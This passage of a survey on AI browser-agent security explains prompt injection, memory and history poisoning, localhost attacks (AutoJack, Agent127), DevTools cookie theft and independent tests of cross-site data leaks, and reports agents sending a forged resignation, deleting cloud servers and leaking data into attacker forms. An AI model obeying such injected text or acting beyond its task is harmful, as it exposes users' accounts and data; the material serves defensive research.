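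Zenity Labs separately checked whether a memory saved in ordinary ChatGPT carries over to Atlas. The researchers planted one in ChatGPT, confirmed that Atlas could access it, and found that it changed Atlas's reply to a harmless question. They concluded that an attacker could use a poisoned memory to take control of the browser, but the test did not show that a memory could steer the agent through websites. According to OpenAI's release notes, Atlas cannot access ChatGPT memories in agent mode. If that limit worked as described, a false memory could have misled the user in conversation but not directed the agent's clicks.

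Variants of Radware's ZombieAgent attack could also store instructions in memory without a malicious link. LayerX told OpenAI about the flaw it found but does not mention a fix.

### HistoryFixing and invented visits

Agents may also consult browsing history, which lets a user refer to a page without remembering its address. Atlas could build "browser memories" from the sites a user visited, and OpenAI gave the example of asking for a summary of all the job postings viewed the previous week. The user doesn't write these records, so an agent has some reason to trust them as evidence of what the user has done.

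Zenity's HistoryFixing attack plants false entries in the user's browsing history. It relies on a 16-year-old browser feature and takes a single click, after which an agent that reads the history treats the entries as facts about the user. On Atlas, the agent added the attacker to a private GitHub repository, which exposed the source code. Google's Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Microsoft's Edge leaked the user's whole browsing history. Zenity also lists subtler uses, such as steering users to phishing pages or to products the attacker wants recommended.

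Suppose, for example, that a developer asks an agent to give a new colleague access to their current project. The agent doesn't know the colleague's username, so it searches the browsing history and finds what looks like a recent visit to that person's profile. If an attacker faked the record of that visit, the agent may add the attacker's account as if it were the colleague's.

Such an attack resembles the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues studied, because the false entry need not contain a command. The agent could use the history as a clue and check important details with the user before it grants access or deletes anything, since distrusting the history altogether would make the feature useless.

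HistoryFixing is a one-click attack if the user makes the click that plants the entries, and zero-click in the broad sense if the agent makes it during an ordinary task. OpenAI's rule that pages visited in agent mode stayed out of the history should have made the zero-click version harder on Atlas, provided that the rule also covered entries added by the page itself.

The harm can come long after the planting. Zenity says the entries remain until the user clears the history, which few people do. On Atlas, clearing it also deleted the browser memories based on it, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* explains that browser memories were separate from ChatGPT memories, so clearing the history would not remove instructions planted by LayerX's method. It also would not remove the attacker from the GitHub repository, because GitHub stores that permission, just as Google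 stores a file share.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its own browser agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. This suits attacks that take many steps, because it may be clear only at the end whether the attack worked, for example whether the agent made a bank transfer.

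The attacking model can test an attack before committing to it. It sends a candidate text to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the text and tries again. Radware had refined its ShadowLeak email in a similar way, but OpenAI's attacking model also receives reasoning that the company does not show to outsiders, which should help it find weaknesses before they do.

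In OpenAI's example, the attacking model placed an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent found the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. OpenAI reports that the attacking model could steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

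OpenAI then trained the browser agent to resist the attacks that had worked, and had released the new version to all Atlas users by the time it published its account. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's input. These changes mainly improve soft boundaries. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult and is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Outside experts cited in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) described the risks as "a feature not a bug".

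OpenAI's account does not include success rates from before and after the update, so readers cannot tell how much the training helped. Anthropic's published figures do allow a comparison between models. Zenity reported its two attacks on 11 January 2026, 20 days after OpenAI announced the stronger version, but it does not date its tests, so some may have involved the older version.

OpenAI also advised users to stay logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to give the agent specific instructions. Logged-out mode would have stopped Zenity's WhatsApp attack, because the agent would have had no access to the victim's account on WhatsApp Web. The other two precautions would not have helped, because Atlas didn't ask for confirmation and the victim's instruction was already specific, naming one newsletter in one post.

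The advice also lists completing a purchase and sending an email together as actions for which OpenAI designed its agents to seek confirmation. In Zenity's tests, Atlas protected purchases with a block in code and WhatsApp messages with a line in the system prompt. Users had no easy way to tell which protection was stronger.

### OpenAI's reply and the end of Atlas

OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report on 17 February 2026. It called the risks of prompt injection in such agents meaningful and said that resistance to it was an active area of work. Zenity Labs writes that there is no patch, because reading content and acting on it is the agent's whole purpose. But when Zenity presented the attacks at the Black Hat conference on 5 August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "deployed an update to address the issue" earlier in the year, according to The Indian Express, which cites *Wired*.

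These statements may be compatible. An update that retrains the model or adjusts a classifier can stop the attacks Zenity reported and still leave the agent open to a different attack of the same kind. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls the weaknesses in agentic browsers "design choices, not vulnerabilities", which implies that no single repair would satisfy him. Neither company has published a retest of these attacks on the updated browser.

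OpenAI's release notes for Atlas do not settle the question. They run to 10 March 2026 and mention no change to its defences against injection that year, but they also omit the December update, so OpenAI has evidently made such changes without listing them. They do record that a 24 February change to agent mode made ChatGPT more persistent with repetitive work, such as going through hundreds of emails. That is useful to users, but it could also help an attacker who wants the agent to message every contact in an address book.

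Zenity has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security for AI agents, and CTech reports that it announced a $125 million funding round in the week it presented them. Its account of Atlas is still fairly generous to OpenAI, and includes the defence Zenity could not break as well as those it could. The University of Washington, which sells no such product, has demonstrated a different attack on Atlas, in which one website took information from another. Zenity and LayerX both describe demonstrations and identify no real victims.

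Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, four days after the Black Hat talk. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice. OpenAI had planned the announcement for 9 July. The notice presents the move as a way to offer a more capable browser within ChatGPT and does not mention Zenity's attacks.

The agent's abilities have moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI says in its notice that the app will handle multiple tabs and account logins, so session reuse remains a concern. The company says the protections it added to Atlas also cover browsing in the new app, but it has not specified whether they include the block on purchases. Zenity's results apply to Atlas and do not establish whether the same attacks would work on its successors. But ChatGPT's memories belong to the user's account, so a false memory planted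 while Atlas was in use could still be there.

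## Headless browsers and services on the same machine

Atlas's agent worked in a window, where the user could see the ribbon change colour and press pause. Developers who build their own agents often use a headless browser, which has no visible window. Their agents also tend to run on the same computer as databases, code notebooks and other tools that accept requests from that computer with few checks. In 2026, Microsoft and Zenity each demonstrated attacks in which an agent's browser gave an outsider access to such tools.

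### How software drives a browser

Claude in Chrome controls the browser through an extension. Other agents use an automation protocol such as DevTools or WebDriver, as *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) describes. Web developers already used these protocols to test and debug sites.

To use DevTools, the automation software starts the browser with a switch that opens a control interface, either a network port on the computer or a private channel between the two programs. It then sends the browser a message for each action the model chooses, such as opening an address, clicking at a certain position, typing text, running a script or returning a screenshot. The interface works the same way whether or not the browser has a window.

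Google provides tools of this kind for AI agents. Its *Chrome DevTools for agents* suggests tasks such as pretending to be in Berlin and checking that a shop's website offers the right branch. A developer can test a public website this way without giving the agent any personal logins.

Unlike a script on a web page, the control interface is not bound by the same-origin policy, and it can read every cookie in the browser, including HttpOnly cookies, which scripts can't read. Its port normally requires no password, so any program on the computer that can connect to it can control the browser.

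### Saved profiles and exported cookies

A newly installed headless browser isn't logged in to anything. Developers commonly log in once by hand and let the agent reuse the session, because a CAPTCHA or a code sent to a phone would often stop the agent if it had to log in each time.

One way to give a headless browser the developer's logins is to save a browser's *profile*, the folder that holds its cookies, history, settings and any saved passwords. Automation software can start the headless browser with that folder, which leaves it logged in wherever the developer was. The other way is to export the cookies to a file and load them into a fresh browser. The developer can limit the export to a single site, whereas a profile gives the agent every login in it.

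Both methods get past multi-factor authentication because the site relies on the session cookie after checking the second factor, as the security company Elastic explains. If a file of exported cookies is unencrypted, a thief only needs to read it. Device-bound sessions would make a stolen file useless fairly quickly, but they would also stop a developer from moving a login to an agent on another machine.

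### Chrome's restriction on remote debugging

Thieves have used the same control interface to steal cookies. Older versions of Chrome on Windows encrypted cookies so that other people's accounts on the computer couldn't read them, but malware running in the user's own account could decrypt them. In 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which ties decryption to Chrome itself. Google's *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reports that this type of account hijacking fell substantially.

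Attackers responded by getting Chrome to decrypt the cookies for them. Their malware started Chrome with remote debugging switched on and requested the cookies through the control interface. People had discussed this method since 2018, but Google saw it become more common after the new encryption arrived. The security company Red Canary found it in several malware families, including newer versions of Remcos, a program that lets criminals control a victim's computer remotely. Unlike the demonstrations on browser agents, these were real thefts, but they involved no AI agent.

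Since version 136, released in 2025, Chrome has ignored its two remote-debugging switches for the default profile. Anyone who wants to use them must specify a different profile folder, where Chrome encrypts data with a different key. Copying the default profile into another folder should therefore not help a thief, because Chrome could not decrypt the copied cookies. The restriction applies on Windows, macOS and Linux, but not to Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, or to Chrome for Testing, a version intended for automation.

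A developer can therefore no longer use these switches to give an agent the logins in their everyday Chrome profile. They can instead create a separate profile for the agent and log in to their accounts there, but that profile has less protection than the default one because the switches still work on it. Malware on the computer could start Chrome with the agent's folder and request the cookies for any account the developer has logged in to there.

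The change does not limit extensions such as Claude in Chrome, which work in the everyday profile with the user's permission. It also does not stop every attack through DevTools. The Hacker News' *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers* describes one that still works on running browsers, although the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer.

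### What disappears with the window

A person watching a browser may notice the agent leaving the site they sent it to or filling in a form unrelated to the task. With a headless browser, they would have to find this in a log afterwards, if the developer kept one. The same is true of agents that run on a provider's servers, such as the one in ShadowLeak.

Permission dialogs also need someone present to answer them. A browser normally asks the user before it gives a website access to the camera or the user's location. In a headless browser, the developer has to grant such permissions in advance or accept that the requests will fail. Websites also show their own pop-ups to ask whether the user wants to delete something. Automation software can answer these in code, so the website may record a confirmation that no human gave.

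The most important drawback of a headless browser may be that nobody is watching who could stop the task. An agent that goes through hundreds of records overnight can repeat a harmful action many times before anyone checks. But a visible window is weak protection, as Comet's background search of the disk showed.

Malware authors hide the browser window for the same reason. Red Canary found malware that ran Chrome without a window or placed the window off-screen. These settings appear in the command that starts the browser, so companies can use security software to look for them on staff computers. But a legitimate headless agent may start its browser the same way. To tell the two apart, companies also need to know which program started the browser and what it did next.

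### Browser Use and its list of approved sites

If nobody is watching, a rule in the software can at least limit which sites the agent visits. Browser Use, the open-source framework that Mudryi and colleagues analysed in May 2025, let developers give the agent a list of approved sites, which was meant to be a hard boundary. The framework checked each address against the list before letting the agent open it.

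Mudryi and colleagues, of the security research company ARIMLABS, found that the check took the wrong part of certain addresses as the site's name, so it approved them even though the browser would go to a different site. An attacker who was already steering the agent could send it to a site outside the list, including one they controlled. This mattered most to developers who had given the agent passwords and relied on the list to keep it away from untrusted sites.

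Browser Use fixed the flaw in its address check, CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.45, which was available before the analysis was published. The analysis also demonstrated prompt injection and credential theft. The fix restores a limit on where the agent can go, even though a page can still influence the model.

Even with a correct list of approved pages, a script on one of those pages can still contact other addresses if the software checks only the pages the agent opens. One of those addresses might belong to a program on the agent's own computer.

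### The trust placed in local requests

Every computer can refer to itself by a network address, usually written as 127.0.0.1 or *localhost*. A program that listens only on this address cannot receive connections directly from other computers. Developers use it for tools they want to open in a browser but keep off the network, and they often set no password. A password seemed to add little because only programs already running on the computer could connect.

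Web browsers weakened this assumption before agents did, because they run code from strangers' websites and that code can open connections to the computer it runs on. Oasis Security found an attack, ClawJacked, in which a website reached the local gateway of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's machine. The gateway links the agent to the user's other services, and Security Buzz's *The Hidden Risk of AI Agents Running on Your Laptop* points out that an attacker who controls the gateway may gain access to all of them.

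A local tool can check the header that identifies where a request came from and refuse requests from outside sites, as websites do to prevent request forgery. This works against an ordinary malicious page because the page's script cannot change the header.

Some tools are also more exposed than their owners realise. Cyera's *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (August 2026) examines NemoClaw, which runs an agent in a sandbox, and Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Ollama normally listens only on the computer's own address, which the sandbox cannot reach, so NemoClaw made it listen on every network connection the computer had. This made the model easier for outsiders to reach, but NemoClaw still reported to the user that Ollama was on localhost.

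### AutoJack

On 18 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, a tool its research division built for trying out teams of AI agents. The researchers used an agent's headless browser to reach AutoGen Studio on the same computer and make it run a program of their choice.

AutoGen Studio had to be able to start programs because it supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and many MCP tools are small programs that run locally. The developer's browser sent requests to start these programs through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can keep sending messages.

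For the demonstration, the researchers built a simple agent that summarised web pages. They entered the address of a malicious page, and the agent loaded it in its headless browser. A script on the page opened a connection to AutoGen Studio and passed it a command to run. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio started the Windows calculator under the developer's account. An attacker could have run something harmful with the same permissions.

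AutoGen Studio had a login check for most of its functions, but the check skipped MCP connections because the developers expected the code that handled those connections to do its own check. They never added that check, so turning on GitHub or Microsoft login would have protected the rest of the tool but not the MCP connections.

AutoGen Studio also took the command from the address used to open the connection. It did not check that the command would start an MCP tool, so the command could start any program on the computer.

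The remaining protection was a check that the connection came from a local page. Wherever it runs, a headless browser reports which site served a page, just as an ordinary browser does, so the check should have rejected a page from the attacker's own domain. Microsoft's explanation, that the check failed because the headless browser was on the same computer, is therefore incomplete. The researchers ran the whole demonstration on a single workstation, so the test page may also have had a local address. If it did, a page on the open internet would have needed another way past this check.

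Checking the header is a much weaker defence against agents that can run code as well as browse. Software other than a browser can put anything in the header, so an attacker who steers such an agent can claim that the connection came from a local page. Requiring a login is safer because the attacker would have to supply a credential.

AutoJack depended much less on the model than the attacks on Comet and Atlas did. The browser ran the malicious page's script as soon as the page loaded, so the model did not have to believe anything on the page or choose a harmful action. Microsoft notes that its filter for injected instructions might catch the text that steers an agent to such a page, but it does not intercept the script. The attack also did not reuse a logged-in session, because AutoGen Studio required no login.

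Whether the attack needs a user's action depends on how the agent reaches the malicious page. In Microsoft's demonstration, a person entered the address. Microsoft also describes an attacker leaving a comment on a news site that leads the agent to the page during another task, which would be zero-click in the broad sense. That version needs auto-follow, but only to open one page.

#### Which versions were affected

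Microsoft reported that the vulnerable feature had never been in a release on PyPI, the public repository developers use to install Python software. This is true of the stable releases. Microsoft inspected the current stable release, 0.4.2.2, and found no MCP connection in it, so developers who installed AutoGen Studio in the usual way were not exposed.

The Hacker News (2026) found that two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, did contain the vulnerable code. The standard installer ignores pre-releases unless the developer asks for one, so few people are likely to have installed them. But when The Hacker News checked in June, neither build had been withdrawn, and PyPI had no corrected version to replace them. Developers who had built the software from source during the affected period were also exposed, but they could get the repaired code from GitHub.

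The repaired version of AutoGen Studio stores the command on the server and gives the browser a one-time identifier for it. It refuses connections that use an unknown identifier. MCP requests now go through the normal login check, but the check does nothing if the developer runs the tool without logins. Microsoft advises developers of such tools to list the programs that may run, but it does not mention such a list among the repairs to AutoGen Studio.

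The Hacker News reported no use of AutoJack against real victims. Microsoft tested its own software, though it also recommended many of its security products in its account.

### Agent127

AutoJack used a script, which a local tool can try to recognise as coming from an outside page. In a set of attacks that Zenity calls Agent127, apparently named after the address 127.0.0.1, the agents opened the local tools themselves. These agents ran in agentic browsers rather than headless ones, and the visible window did not prevent the attacks.

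| Browser | Block on local pages | Local tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | None | Ollama and Open WebUI | Attacker controlled the computer |
| Gemini in Chrome | Bypassed | Jupyter notebook | Attacker controlled the computer |
| Edge | Bypassed | pgAdmin | Corrupted an entire SQL database |

This did not require a flaw in the tools. A Jupyter notebook is a web page where people write code and run it on their computer, so an agent that can type and click there can also run code. PgAdmin is a web page for managing databases, and an agent that opens it can change whatever its user is allowed to change. Open WebUI provides a chat page for models running in Ollama and can be extended with Python code. Zenity does not explain how Comet used it, but reports that the result was a *reverse shell*, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker and waits for commands.

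When an agent opens a tool's own page, its request has the same local address and header as one the developer sends by clicking the button. The address shows that the request came from the right computer, and the header shows that it came from the tool's own page. Like a session cookie, neither shows whether the user or a stranger's text caused the request.

A password would have stopped AutoJack, because the headless browser had no login for AutoGen Studio. But it may not help when the agent shares the developer's browser. A developer who uses Jupyter every day is probably already logged in to it, and the agent can reuse that session. Microsoft also recommends running the agent under a separate user account on the computer, or in a container or virtual machine. The agent's requests then don't carry the developer's identity, unless the developer gives it the same logins again.

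Zenity presents Agent127 as zero-click. SC Media reports that Zenity's researchers used a calendar invitation to take over a computer through Comet in about five seconds at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The earlier calendar attack on Comet began with an ordinary request from the user, but Zenity does not say what the user asked for in each Agent127 test. Zenity identifies no real victims.

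SC Media attributes the Comet takeover to the browser's ability to read and write local files, whereas Zenity attributes it to Ollama and Open WebUI. They may be describing separate demonstrations. If Zenity's account is right, blocking file addresses would not have prevented the takeover, because Comet reached those tools at ordinary web addresses on the local machine.

Zenity's descriptions of the other browsers also vary. In the summary of a 2026 talk, Bargury says that Gemini and Edge "add untethered localhost access", but Zenity writes on its own page that both tried to block local pages and that the researchers quickly got past the blocks. Google and Microsoft would have to reverse a product decision if the access is intentional, whereas they can fix a failed block as an ordinary bug.

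According to SC Media, Google patched everything Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 reward, which suggests that Google treated its failed block as a bug. The other four companies said they could not reproduce some of the findings, did not consider them worth fixing or already knew about them. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* adds that some companies defended the behaviour as intended. Neither outlet reports Microsoft's answer about local pages, so the pgAdmin attack may still work in Edge.

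## Independent tests of how well agents keep websites apart

Companies that sell AI security ran most of the tests described so far, and they chose which products and attacks to write about. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, instead ran the same tests on seven agentic browsers to see whether an agent would carry data between websites that the browser itself keeps apart. Both work at the University of Washington, which sells no such product, though gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the browsers tested, helped pay for the research.

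### How the researchers tested seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the best-known agentic browsers and the AI features of popular ordinary ones: Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Leo in Brave and AI Mode in Firefox. They left out Safari, whose AI could only summarise pages. They also left out tools meant mainly for automation, such as Amazon's Nova Act, because they were interested in agents that share a browser with a logged-in user. They ran the tests on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each product.

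Some of the settings were more permissive than a cautious user would choose. Atlas's agent ran in logged-in mode, and Claude could act without asking for approval. The researchers also tested Atlas with agent mode switched off.

The test pages were harmless, were on two different domains, and each gave a different fact about a fictional person called Alice. For example, one page said she liked cats and contained a *frame*, a second page displayed inside the first. The page in the frame said she liked horses. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

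The researchers recorded that an agent did something if it succeeded once. If it failed, they tried at least three times, each time in a new chat. A "yes" in their results is therefore more reliable than a "no". An agent that reads a frame on one attempt in five would fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### What the agents could read and do

The table shows the results most relevant to moving data between sites. The last column separates the one browser on which the researchers demonstrated a theft from the three that had the abilities needed for theft.

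| Browser | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed into pages when the user asked | Data theft between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Preconditions present |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Preconditions present |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Preconditions present |
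| Atlas, agent mode off | No | Through chat memory | Only by switching to agent mode | Preconditions not found |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | Preconditions not found |
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No | Preconditions not found |
| AI Mode in Firefox | No | No | No | Preconditions not found |

The browsers that did not read frames from other sites did not read frames from the same site either, so they were stricter than the same-origin policy requires. Firefox clearly had a hard boundary. When the user clicked the summary button, Firefox wrote a request containing only the outer page's text, and the user could read the whole request in the chat. In early trials of Atlas with agent mode off, ChatGPT sometimes included text from a frame in its summary, but in the later, official tests it never did. The researchers suspect that the model's training was responsible, which would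 make this a soft boundary. For most of the products, they could not tell whether the boundary was hard or soft.

Copilot in Edge was strict about frames within a page, seemingly not detecting them at all, but it was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different sites. The risk was limited in February because Copilot could not type into pages, so it had no obvious way to pass on what it read.

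Every agent had access to private data because it saw pages as the user did, with content personalised by the user's cookies. Atlas's agent and Claude also read text that the researchers had typed into a password field, even though the screen showed only dots. A password could therefore enter the model's input before the user submitted it to any site.

### A hostile advert on a trusted page

Suppose a user is logged in to a trusted site and opens a page that shows private details next to an advert. An attacker controls the advert, which is a frame from another site. The same-origin policy stops the advert's code from reading the rest of the page.

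The user asks the agent to summarise the page. The agent reads the private details and the advert's text as one sequence, and the advert's text includes an instruction to put the summary into a form inside the advert. The agent types the summary there, and the form submits itself to the attacker's server. The browser enforces the same-origin policy throughout, because the advert's code reads only what the agent typed into the advert's own form.

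This is an ordinary-task attack because the user only asks for a summary. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that agents are still vulnerable to attacks that would not fool human users. This attack is an example, since few people would copy their account details into an advert that asked for them.

The researchers made the theft work on Atlas in agent mode. They also made it work in the other direction, with a hostile outer page that took text from a frame. The second version would be harder to use on the real web because the sensitive site has to let other sites display it in a frame, and its cookies have to work there. Modern sites generally prevent one or the other. The first version would be easier because sites that carry adverts already display other people's content.

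*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites earlier research which found that 92 per cent of web pages include content from outside parties, and that the median site among the thousand most popular includes content from 66 of them. This content doesn't always stay in frames. An outside party's script can write directly into the main page, and the browser then treats the result as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser attributed 58.7 per cent of outside parties' elements to the site itself. An agent that refused to read frames from other sites would still read the text in those elements.

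OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The paper calls the injection simplified, and the pages held invented facts instead of private data. The test shows that Atlas's agent would take text from one site and submit it to another, but not how often a disguised instruction in a real advert would have worked. OpenAI's objection is narrow, though, because shortly before the university's tests began, Zenity had told the company about injections that got past Atlas's defences in realistic tasks.

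### Preconditions in three other browsers

Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet could all read frames from other sites and type into pages, but the researchers had no prompt injection that worked on them. When the researchers put plain instructions on a page and asked each agent to follow them, Atlas's agent complied and the other three refused.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try hard to overcome these refusals, because they were studying what an agent could reach once an injection had succeeded. Zenity had reported working injections against Comet and Claude in Chrome by the end of 2025, so attackers could achieve that first step. But the study did not combine such an injection with a theft between frames, so its result for these three browsers shows only what they are able to do.

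The same applies to forged actions, in which a hostile page uses the agent to change something on another site. In one test, Claude followed instructions in a frame and ran code that altered the trusted page containing the frame. It did so only after the user told it to go ahead, so the test showed that Claude could alter the page but did not demonstrate an attack.

The researchers also describe a risk that needs no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats when answering questions about a new page. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals it had read about on several pages. A user might visit a fake bank site that gives a false telephone number, then ask for the bank's number weeks later and get the false one. The researchers did not test this with a real phishing page.

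These results date quickly. In earlier tests Gemini lacked one precondition, the ability to type into pages, but Google added it by releasing Auto Browse while the study was under way. Atlas, the only browser on which the theft worked, no longer exists. Copilot in Edge could not operate web pages in February, but by August Zenity was presenting an attack in which an agent in Edge operated a database tool. If that agent could also read tabs from different sites, Edge would now have the preconditions too, but neither team tested both abilities together.

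Brave, Google and Microsoft sent the researchers responses that the paper calls thoughtful. Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied by publication. The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution, and single out Claude in Chrome because it can run code in any page.

### Trail of Bits' trust zones

The university's tests concentrated on one route between sites. In January 2026 Trail of Bits, a company that audits software security, published a more general model of how data moves through an agentic browser. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four *trust zones*, areas that should not exchange data without a check:

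- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, usually those of the company that runs the model
- browsing origins, meaning each website where the user has private data
- the external network, which includes the attacker's pages and documents

Each tool the agent can use moves data between zones. The model names four kinds of movement that become violations when nothing controls them.

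| Violation | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads a hostile web page or PDF |
| Context in | From a user's website into the chat | The agent opens a page where the user is logged in |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into a user's website or browser records | The agent logs the user in to a different account |
| Context out | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens an address that contains private text |

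In one of the company's tests, the user asked the agent to summarise a document that an attacker had posted online. The agent read the document (injection) and followed its instructions to visit a different site where the user was logged in. It found the user's name there (context in), then opened a web address containing the name (context out). Injection alone could only have changed what the agent told the user. Injection with context out could have leaked the conversation, and adding context in gave the attacker data from the user's account.

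These three violations correspond closely to Willison's three conditions for data theft. "Reverse context in" covers something his conditions leave out. In another test, a page made the agent open a link that logged in to the attacker's account. The user might then type private information into it, believing the account to be their own. This attack did not require the agent to read any private data.

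Trail of Bits found that restricting which sites an agent could contact did not reliably prevent leaks, because permitted requests could carry small amounts of data. It also noted that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so an attacker who steers the agent to a malicious page may be able to exploit a known flaw in the browser.

The company does not name the products it attacked, because their makers declined to coordinate publication. Readers can't check which versions were vulnerable or whether the makers have fixed them. The tests show that each kind of violation occurred in at least one real product, but not how common each kind is.

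### The audit of Comet before its launch

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the AI features of its Comet browser before releasing it. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail. Trail of Bits attributes the problem to the assistant not treating outside content as untrusted.

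Perplexity therefore knew before the launch that injected text could lead Comet into a user's mailbox. It has published an account of how it addressed the findings. Even so, Brave used Comet to take a one-time password from Gmail in July 2025, the month Perplexity announced the browser. The audit became public only in February 2026, so the browser's first users could not consider it.

Perplexity paid for this work, which makes it less independent than the university's study. But a paid audit can find flaws before anyone outside the company has the product. The findings come from a test and involve no real victims.

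### What Unit 42 found on the web

None of these tests can show whether criminals use such attacks. Two surveys in 2026 looked for evidence of this by searching real web pages for text aimed at AI systems.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the first, *Fooling AI Agents*, on 3 March. Using the company's own monitoring data, the team describes 12 cases in detail and counts 22 techniques that people used to hide or phrase their instructions. The report does not give the total number of pages the team found, so readers cannot convert its percentages into numbers of attacks.

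The most common aim, at 28.6 per cent, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Destroying data accounted for 14.2 per cent, and getting past AI content moderation for 9.5 per cent. About three-quarters of the pages contained a single injected instruction. Of the instructions, 37.8 per cent were in plain view, more than the demonstrations might suggest.

Four of the 12 cases come closest to the attacks on browser agents, because the text was meant to make an agent spend money. In one case the agent was supposed to make a donation, in another to buy running shoes, in a third to buy a paid subscription, and in the fourth to send $5,000 through PayPal. An agent in a browser logged in to PayPal might be able to send the money, but Unit 42 does not report that any agent did.

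Unit 42 gives most attention to a scam advert for military glasses, which it first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. The target was an advertising platform's checking system, not a user's browser. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection, but its evidence supports only the weaker claim that people are publishing instructions that would do harm if an agent obeyed them. The team rates severity by what the page's author wanted, because it has little information about which attempts work. A page with instructions to delete an agent's database therefore rates as critical even if no agent that reads it can access a database. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells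 products for detecting such pages and lists them in the article.

### What Google found in a web archive

For a survey published in April 2026, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. They first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless, such as articles that explained prompt injection to researchers, so they used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and people then reviewed the results.

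Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as hidden requests for an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, some wanted assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems away. One site had instructions meant to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

The researchers found few attempts to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than the attacks security researchers had published in 2025. Other pages contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google considered these commands unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

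Malicious examples increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not publish the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Two snapshots three months apart are also weak evidence of a lasting trend. Google still expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate more of their work.

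Google's description of mostly crude experiments is more convincing than Unit 42's claims of weaponisation. Unit 42's own figures partly support Google's description, since the largest category, irrelevant output, is one that Unit 42 rates as low severity. Google has an interest here too, as the maker of Gemini in Chrome, but its search method is easier to inspect and the archive is open to others.

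Both surveys counted text on pages, so neither shows that browser agent users were harmed. Hostile instructions on a page have no effect unless an agent reads and follows them. To establish harm, the researchers would have needed records of what agents did after reading the pages, or reports from victims.

### Attacks the surveys would miss

The surveys also did not cover where many of the demonstrated attacks began. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak started with an email, the main attack on Comet with a calendar invitation, and the attacks on Atlas with comments on X. Common Crawl contains no private mailboxes or calendars and leaves out most social media, including X. Google has said it will study social media separately.

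A search for familiar phrases would also miss some of the most effective text. Zenity's invitation to Comet presented the attacker's steps as a way to accept a meeting, and agent data injection needs no instruction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published similar findings in the same week as Google. Forcepoint also relied on recognisable phrases, so its search has much the same limitation.

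A victim might also have little to report after a successful attack, because the agent can still return the summary they asked for. They may learn only that someone has taken over an account, and may blame a stolen password.

The companies that run the models are better placed to find such cases, because their systems process both the page's text and the agent's actions that follow. If one of them reported how often hostile text reached its users' agents and how often the agents obeyed it, that would answer the question that the two surveys could not.

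## Isolation measures

Isolation measures can protect an agent from many of these attacks even if its model follows every instruction it reads. Some remove the agent's access to the user's accounts and files. Others limit where it can send what it has read, or keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions. All of them also prevent the agent from doing some tasks that users want.

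### Removing access

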